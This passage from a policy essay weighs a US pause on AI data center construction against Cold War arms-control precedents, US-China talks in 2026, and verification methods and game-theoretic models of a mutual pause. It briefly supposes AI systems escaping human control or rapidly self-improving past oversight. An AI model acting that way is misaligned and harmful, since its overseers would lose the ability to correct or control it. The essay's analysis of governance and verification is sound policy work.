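Gorbachev had already proposed the naval step in 1989, but the United States wasn't interested. The National Security Archive (2016) attributes Bush's change of mind to the failed coup against Gorbachev in August 1991, which convinced Bush that time was running out. With the Soviet Union falling apart, both presidents had reason to fear that someone else would get hold of its weapons. This is the closest of the four cases to the situation pause advocates describe, in which two rivals face a danger that neither fully controls. Going first was also much faster than negotiating a treaty. The one on long-range weapons that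 the two countries had signed in July took nine years.

### What separated success from failure

McDonnell compared the test moratorium with two other attempts at nuclear cooperation and concluded that rivals are more likely to cooperate when neither expects to gain on the other, when leaders think in years or decades, and when cheating is hard to hide. The four first moves also differed in how easily the country making them could reverse them.

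| First move | Cost to the country that moved first | Could the rival see it? | Could the country quickly reverse it? | Did the rival want the same limit? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet test halt, 1958 | Low | Yes, except for small underground tests | Yes | Partly | 34 months without tests, then a burst of testing |
| American atmospheric halt, 1963 | Low | Yes | Fairly quickly | Yes | A lasting treaty within eight weeks |
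| American biological renunciation, 1969 | Low | Only in part | No | No | A treaty that the Soviet Union secretly broke |
| American nuclear cuts, 1991 | Low | Only in part | Not for the destroyed warheads | Yes | Similar Soviet cuts within eight days |

What each rival already wanted best fits how it responded. Khrushchev already wanted to end nuclear tests when Kennedy stopped them, and Gorbachev had asked for some of the cuts that Bush made. But in 1969, the people with influence over Soviet biology wanted a bigger weapons program.

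Being able to see whether a rival is cheating helps, but it isn't enough to secure an agreement. In 1955, Eisenhower proposed that the superpowers let each other's planes photograph their territory. Any cheating on this arrangement would have been obvious at once, but the Soviet Union refused within two weeks. The United States had much more to gain, because the locations of its bases were already well known and those of Soviet bases weren't.

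Being able to reverse a unilateral step quickly seems to matter less than Osgood's rules imply. Bush could not easily have replaced the warheads he gave up, but the United States still had thousands of others, so it would have lost little if Gorbachev had done nothing.

In all four cases, the country that moved first gave up nothing its leaders thought they badly needed, so the cases provide almost no evidence about what happens when a country moves first by giving up something important. It is also unclear how much the first move mattered, because a rival that already wanted a limit might have accepted an offer alone. This uncertainty matters for the choice between halting first and offering to stop if China does. The three American proposals that failed before 1963, and the speed of the exchange in 1991, suggest that acting first can achieve more than an offer alone, mainly when the rival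 is already close to agreeing.

### How a construction halt compares

A pause in one state meets Osgood's conditions fairly well. It sets American developers back between a few hours and two weeks, and the governor can end it. But nobody has announced one as an invitation for China to reciprocate, and a governor can't negotiate with Beijing. The federal government could, for instance, stop issuing new permits for the largest sites for six months and invite China to do the same.

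A national halt like the one Sanders proposes would be one of the largest first steps available. Within a year, it could put American AI five to ten months behind where it would otherwise be, which might be the whole American lead. No first mover in the four cases risked anything comparable. Kennedy's halt also applied only as long as other countries held back, whereas the Moratorium Act's halt would continue whatever they did.

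China could tell within weeks whether American builders had stopped. A large data center takes up a lot of land and needs substations and cooling equipment, and satellites can photograph an idle site as easily as a busy one. But the photographs wouldn't show what American companies were doing with the chips they already had, and much of the progress in AI would continue inside existing buildings, as weapons development continued underground after 1963.

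The main weakness of a construction halt is that restarting takes time. When the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961, the United States followed with an underground test two weeks later, but it was too hurried to be of much scientific use. Builders who stop work on a data center lose their crews and their places in the queues for equipment. If a national halt lasted a year, China didn't respond, and American companies then needed six months to bring the first new capacity online, they would go 18 months without adding compute. By Scott Alexander's estimate of what compute is worth, that would leave them about 7.5 to 15 months behind where they would otherwise have been, instead of the 5 to 10 months caused by the year's halt alone.

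Washington could reduce this problem by letting companies finish their buildings and grid connections but not install chips. The companies could then restart in weeks or months. But the halt would be harder to see from outside, because a finished building without chips looks much like a full one. Limits that are easier to reverse tend to be harder for a rival to check. A pause in training, for example, would be even quicker to reverse and almost invisible.

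Whether China wants limits of its own has to be judged from its present conduct, but the Cold War cases suggest that being behind could be an obstacle. If both countries stopped building today, the United States would still have about seven times as much AI compute as China. Eisenhower's scientists liked the test ban partly because it would preserve an American lead, and McDonnell finds it puzzling that the Soviet Union proposed it. A country that is behind may also dislike inspections, even if it intends to keep its promises. Khrushchev later wrote that foreign inspectors would have discovered that the Soviet Union was "in a relatively weak position."

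If the United States stopped alone for a while, China would catch up somewhat and might then find an equal freeze more attractive. Pause advocates could see this as a way to reach an agreement, but people who raise the race objection want to keep the United States from losing any of its lead.

### Where weapons are a poor comparison

Governments owned the weapons in all four cases, so a president could stop a program with an order. Private companies own American data centers, and they have investors, customers and employees who lose money when construction stops. The nuclear laboratories and the Pentagon lobbied hard against the test ban, but nobody's pension depended on nuclear tests. An AI halt would face much broader pressure to end, so a rival would find it less credible.

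A country's need for weapons also depends heavily on what its rival has. When Bush withdrew American short-range nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union had less use for its own. American restraint wouldn't reduce China's interest in AI for its factories and hospitals in the same way, because those uses are valuable whatever the United States does. Nuclear technology has civilian uses too, but a country can run power plants and hospitals without testing or deploying bombs. Civilian and military biology are harder to tell apart, because vaccine laboratories can look much like biological weapons laboratories. Ovchinnikov used the promise of weapons to fund science he wanted anyway. The biological case is also the one in which the Soviet Union cheated. One case can't establish a rule, but it is a warning for anyone who hopes to limit AI by treaty.

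The comparison can also be too pessimistic. A warhead mainly threatens the other side, whereas an AI system that escapes control could harm the country that built it. A Chinese government that believed this would have a reason to hold back even if it didn't trust American promises.

Nuclear fallout is a partial precedent, since countries that tested weapons endangered their own citizens. According to Burr and Montford, a 2001 American government study tentatively concluded that fallout may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. Fear of fallout brought the campaign against testing much of its public support, as electricity bills and noise do for the campaign against data centers. That fear also helped lead three governments to sign a treaty. They then moved their tests underground, which produced far less fallout, and kept improving their weapons.

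## Whether China would match American limits and how they could be checked

Nobody knows whether China would match an American limit on data centers, because the United States has never offered one. The best evidence is what Xi Jinping and Donald Trump agreed on AI at their three meetings in 2026. Articles in state newspapers and statements by individual scientists are weaker evidence, since neither commits the Chinese government to anything.

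### What the two governments agreed in 2026

After Trump visited Beijing in May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the two governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September Xi visited Washington, and the two governments set up a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Their announcements, reprinted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

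CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it isn't clear what kind of incident would justify using the AI safety channel. In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

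The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Before the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi used the meeting to call for coordination to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails", which is a very vague term.

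None of these agreements limits chips, training or construction, and they require China to give up very little. Some of the language is also old. Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and China's 2023 proposal for governing AI already included the line about human control. Xi probably made no new concession in Shenzhen.

Still, the Chinese government has shown some willingness to discuss AI safety. On the day Xi asked for coordination, Trump said the United States opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The meeting also went ahead despite new American restrictions on AI chips, which CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists among the strains on the relationship.

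An AI governance center at Fudan University in Shanghai notes that trade negotiators now handle most of the AI talks, and expects them to focus on export controls and the governance of models. If that is right, China might ask for easier access to American chips in return for accepting any limit. That access is what Dario Amodei and many people who raise the race objection most want to deny China.

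### What China proposes and what it is building

China has its own program for governing AI. Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and in July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. A year later it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly developing ones, at a conference in Shanghai, according to Asia Times (2026). The 2023 and 2025 proposals favor wider access to AI and a larger role for developing countries, and they oppose technology barriers like American export controls. They include safety principles but no cap on compute or model capability.

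In Roll Call's *Trump-Xi summit underscores risk of outright data center bans* (2026), the former senators Saxby Chambliss and Kent Conrad write that China's five-year plan sets the AI industry a target of $1.4 trillion, and that the country is getting ready to have twice as much data center capacity by 2030. Doubling over four or five years means growth of about 15 to 19 percent a year, while S&P Global expects the power draw of American data centers to grow by 28 percent in 2026.

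Chambliss and Conrad are right that China isn't holding back now. But its building plans are weak evidence of how it would respond to a deal, because nobody has offered it one, so it has no reason to plan for one.

A limit that restrained both countries would probably have to apply to chips rather than data centers. China is short of chips, while American developers are short of places to put them. Under a mutual freeze on new data centers, China could keep installing Huawei's chips in the ones it has, so it would give up relatively little and the United States would give up far more.

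### How Beijing answered Amodei

In a September essay, Amodei asked AI companies to slow down and Washington to tighten chip controls. Two Chinese ministries replied. The commerce ministry called the essay proof of American "technological hegemony", and Stan remarks that the ministry treated one executive's blog post as if it were White House policy. Guo, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson, was milder, saying that all parties should develop AI openly and that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would get in the way of good governance. Neither reply addressed whether China would slow down if American companies did.

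The Global Times, a tabloid owned by the Communist Party's main newspaper, was harsher. It quoted the technology policy commentator Xiang Ligang, who called the proposal groundless and hostile. It also quoted Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) then reported that Chinese experts believe Amodei and the American officials who reject a moratorium both want to contain China. One of these experts, the telecom analyst Ma Jihua, predicted that "no company will actually slow down" and said that each wants the others to.

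Pause advocates could answer Ma by pointing to a country that had really stopped building. But Ma also thinks American companies want a slowdown because they are ahead, and an equal freeze would keep them ahead.

Chinese scientists have been more receptive. Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, who joined Sanders's discussion in April, both favored cooperation on safety, and Fudan University (2026) calls the long-term prospects for it promising. Xue chairs a national expert committee, so officials presumably hear his views, but he doesn't set policy.

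### Whether China is behind the opposition

American officials and investors often say that China is stirring up opposition to data centers. There is some evidence that people in China have tried to do this, but very little evidence that they succeeded.

Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* reports that the social media company X investigated 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts and found about 200 that posted about AI and energy in a way that could manipulate the debate. The posts described strain on the grid and higher bills, and some had cartoons of data center operators getting rich at the public's expense. If slowing American construction were a priority for whoever ran the 200,000 accounts, more than one in a thousand would probably have worked on it. X may have missed some, but its owner, Elon Musk, needs data centers for his own AI business and had good reason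 to want a higher count.

OpenAI reported in June that it had disrupted two covert networks linked to China that had used ChatGPT to produce material about tariffs and AI's energy use. WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that it had "found no evidence of meaningful breakout", which means hardly anyone outside the network passed the data center messages on.

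Experts who spoke to WIRED doubted that China was funding the protests, and thought any foreign interference was adding to existing tensions. The analytics company Graphika had followed the debate on several platforms for a year, and its analyst Dina Sadek said that Americans were leading it. The two exceptions she knew of were a network of AI-generated avatars that occasionally mentioned American technology companies, and a group of Facebook pages, often run from Bangladesh, that may exist only to earn advertising money.

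Industry groups have collected more examples of foreign posts against data centers, but they admit they can't say how many come from China or its proxies. The examples in Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* came from accounts in South Asia, Africa and Poland. One repeated complaints about a Meta data center in Georgia that The New York Times had already reported. Such an account may be trying to manipulate Americans, but its foreign location doesn't show that Beijing directs it. Jim Prosser, a communications consultant, doubts that a Chinese operation could get the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of New York to agree.

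Even if Beijing does promote the opposition, that doesn't show that opposing data centers helps China. Foreign influence campaigns often push whatever divides Americans, and one of OpenAI's two networks may have cared as little about data centers as the other did about tariffs. The people running such a campaign can also be wrong about its effects. They may hope to end the American lead through local bans, but those bans set American developers back by at most two weeks per state.

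A policy can also help both countries. The Soviet Union supported Western campaigns against nuclear weapons, and the 1963 test ban still spared Americans a great deal of fallout. Xi promotes human control of AI, but nobody concludes from this that Americans should want to lose control of it. China's support for a policy would show that the policy harms Americans only if every Chinese gain were an American loss, and pause advocates deny that.

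If Beijing spends effort on slowing American construction, it probably values a slowdown, and Washington could ask for something in return. This is a good argument against limits that take effect regardless of what China does, like those in the Moratorium Act.

### Checking a mutual limit

Even if China agreed to a limit, each country would want proof that the other was keeping to it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how governments could get that proof. Each country would first declare what AI chips it has and where they are. Inspectors would then visit the data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. They would also monitor the chip factories so that they could count new chips as they are made. None of this needs new technology, but governments would have to let foreign inspectors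 in.

Chips could eventually report their own location. Trusted servers around the world would send a chip a message and time its reply. Signals travel through fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometers of the server. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key to prove which chip sent it, but anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

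Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for hidden data centers, partly because a covert site might be small. Five thousand chips that each use 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, draw 7 megawatts, about a third of the Moratorium Act's threshold. If each chip performed 400 trillion operations a second, together they would reach PauseAI's training limit of 10²⁵ operations in about two months. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several sites, which makes small sites more useful to a cheater.

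A few huge campuses are much easier to watch. A one-gigawatt campus holds about 700,000 chips, the same number as 140 of these small sites combined. One permanent team can inspect it, and its power lines and cooling equipment are easy to photograph from space. Scher and Thiergart think export controls help verification, because fewer governments have to cooperate if the chips are in fewer countries.

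American data center limits could make a treaty harder to verify if they exempt small sites. To stay under New York's 50-megawatt threshold, a developer could split a one-gigawatt campus into 21 sites of up to 49 megawatts each. If projects moved abroad, more governments would have to admit inspectors. The effect would probably be small because developers still prefer large sites for training, but people who want a treaty should prefer limits that don't encourage developers to scatter their sites.

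China's first declaration of its chips might be the hardest part. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the computing power smuggled into China differ by about 1.3 million H100-equivalents. If China hid that many, the hidden chips could reach PauseAI's limit in under six hours. China would also have to admit to having chips that the United States had forbidden it to buy. The United States could make an honest declaration easier by promising not to punish anyone for smuggled chips that China declares.

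Inspectors who know where the chips are still have to find out what they are being used for. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data center's operator keep a record of its work and let inspectors rerun samples of it on computers that both countries trust. The operator then has to show that the unexplained computing time is too short for a forbidden training run. The lower the limit, the more of the work has to be explained. A site with 100,000 chips can do about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations a year, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99 percent of its work to rule out a run of 10²⁵ operations. For a limit of 1.2 × 10²⁶, the size of a trillion-parameter run, a little over 90 percent would be enough.

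Inspectors could also limit the speed of connections between groups of chips. Answering questions requires little outside communication, but chips that train a model together must constantly share their adjustments to its parameters. A group of 128 chips running a trillion-parameter model could generate about 25,600 tokens a second. At four bytes each, sending those tokens takes less than 1 megabit a second, so the group could easily serve users through a connection capped at 10 megabits a second. But a full set of adjustments is as large as the model, and sending one through that connection would take more than 18 days. Training requires many thousands of such exchanges, so compression would have to improve enormously to help a cheater.

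Scher and Thiergart, who wrote the report while at MIRI, think governments could probably verify many agreements even at short notice if they badly wanted to. But most of the methods in the report still needed years of research. Better algorithms will also let developers do more with fewer chips, so a fixed limit on training compute would gradually restrict them less.

### How long a country could slow down alone

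Inspections are useful only if the country that discovers cheating still has time to respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how much time that is. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, imagines a leader and a follower six months behind, whose progress comes partly from its own research and partly from copying. As the follower gets closer, it has less to copy and slows down. If the leader stops completely, the time the follower needs to catch up is

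catch-up time = lead × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u,

where u is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research. This version of the formula assumes that the follower's own research runs at a steady speed.

| Share of the follower's progress that comes from copying | Months to catch up from 3 months behind | From 6 months behind | From 9 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
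| None | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 50% | 4.2 | 8.3 | 12.5 |
| 80% | 6 | 12 | 18 |

In Gan's main scenario, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, twice the leader's original six-month lead. If that scenario fits the United States and China, Amodei's rule that American companies can slow down by at most their lead is too strict. But Gan took the 12-month estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then calculated that copying would have to supply 81 percent of the follower's initial progress to produce it. Chinese developers' dependence on American models is substantial but probably not that high, so closing a six-month gap may take closer to 8 months.

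Slowing down is much safer than stopping. In Gan's model, the follower's own research moves at about 13 percent of the leader's full speed, and the follower can never overtake a leader that keeps up at least that pace. The leader could do so with less than 1 percent of its compute. But its lead would keep shrinking, leaving it less time to stop later if a model turned out to be dangerous. When the leader in Gan's model uses 5 percent of its compute for research instead of 50, the time the follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months to as little as 4.5.

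In the model, a short halt by the leading country alone reduces risk almost as much as a halt by both countries. When both race, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent. It falls to 29 percent if the leader alone stops for 12 months and keeps doing safety research, and to 27 percent if both pause for 12 months. A mutual pause does better mainly because it can last longer, and a 24-month mutual pause lowers the chance to 7 percent.

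These figures assume that the danger from both countries ends when the first one finishes developing its most advanced AI. If the follower's AI remains dangerous after that, the leader's halt reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 99 percent to 94 percent, and the 24-month mutual pause reduces it to 79 percent. Gan's starting probabilities are illustrative, but the comparison shows that people who think American success would protect everyone from Chinese mistakes have much more reason to accept a halt by the United States alone.

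Rules that slow only the leader can even raise the total risk. Gan models a rule that makes a company do its research with an older AI system, similar to the 60-to-90-day wait Amodei wants the law to require. If the follower keeps racing, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe from 80 percent to 87 percent, because it delays the leader most at the end, when AI systems are very capable and dangerous and the follower can catch up. Amodei's wait might be shorter than the delay in Gan's model, so the result is a reason for concern about his plan but doesn't show that it would raise the risk.

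### How long a mutual pause could last

Gan then supposes that both countries stop improving their models but keep adding chips. A country that starts cheating later has more compute, so it catches up faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch the leader if it began cheating at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it began after a year, and 5.7 months if it began after two years.

Whether cheating pays depends on the chance of getting caught in time. In Gan's example, the pause is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance 3.2 and an open race 1. If a country caught cheating ends up in the race, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery reaches 32 percent. When inspectors make m discoveries a month on average and the other country has w months to respond, that chance is 1 − e^(−mw), so

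m ≥ 0.383 / w.

More inspection costs more, and neither country will pay more than it gains from the pause. With Gan's cost figures, they would pay for enough inspection to produce at most 0.0556 discoveries a month. The response window must therefore be at least 0.383 / 0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time drops below this window after 18.9 months, and after that the two countries would not pay for enough inspection to sustain the pause.

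| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspection costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never holds |

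Gan calculated these dates from invented values and does not present them as forecasts. They may also be too optimistic. A 32 percent chance of discovery makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheated anyway would go undetected about two times in three. Cutting that to one in ten at the start of the pause would take about three and a half times as much inspection as the countries are willing to pay for.

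The model suggests that data center limits would be more useful for prolonging a pause than for what most campaigns have in mind. The time available to respond to Chinese cheating shrinks because both countries keep adding compute. If China stopped adding chips too, its catch-up time would stop falling, and the pause could last longer. An American construction ban alone couldn't do this, because the response time depends on how fast China's compute grows.

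If the United States stopped first and waited until China had almost caught up, a later agreement could be harder to keep, because the United States would have little time to respond to cheating once the mutual pause began. But a smaller American lead might also make China more willing to keep the agreement, since a country that expects to do badly in a race gains less from a pause and has more reason to cheat. In Gan's example, if the leader would win 60 percent of the control at stake in a race instead of half, the pause holds for only 2.9 months. Gan varies these effects separately, so the model doesn't show which is stronger. It does support a short first halt over a long one, because a short halt leaves both sides more time to enforce an agreement.

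### What employees of the leading AI companies asked for

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI research done by AI could speed up until people can't understand or control the results, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

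The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* confirms that the statement does not call for a stop or a pause. In Nolan's (2026) *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network says the signers he had spoken to didn't want a pause. The statement, which Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints in full, doesn't mention data centers, chip exports or China. It sets no limit on compute and no deadline for the tools.

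The signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both of their companies endorsed the statement. OpenAI also helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. By one count that Mowshowitz quotes, only about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google's and DeepMind's.

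People on both sides of the data center debate can support this request. Paying for research on inspections and tamper-resistant chips wouldn't reduce the American lead, which people who raise the race objection want to protect. Pause advocates need the research because without it China and the United States couldn't trust each other to keep a treaty. Dean Ball, who signed as an OpenAI employee, thinks an agreement between those two countries would be enough to begin with.

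Nate Soares of MIRI considers the statement too soft. He objects to its language about realizing AI's potential when the danger is human extinction, and he argues that security measures and oversight won't restrain AI that is rapidly improving itself. But he welcomes the admission that society may need to buy time.

The two sides still disagree about what to do before verification tools exist. Someone who fears a Chinese lead will want working inspections before accepting any limit. A pause advocate may reply that the research could take years and that AI might become uncontrollable before it is finished. The signers also need help from a president who opposes global AI regulation, although his administration could fund verification research without agreeing to any rules.
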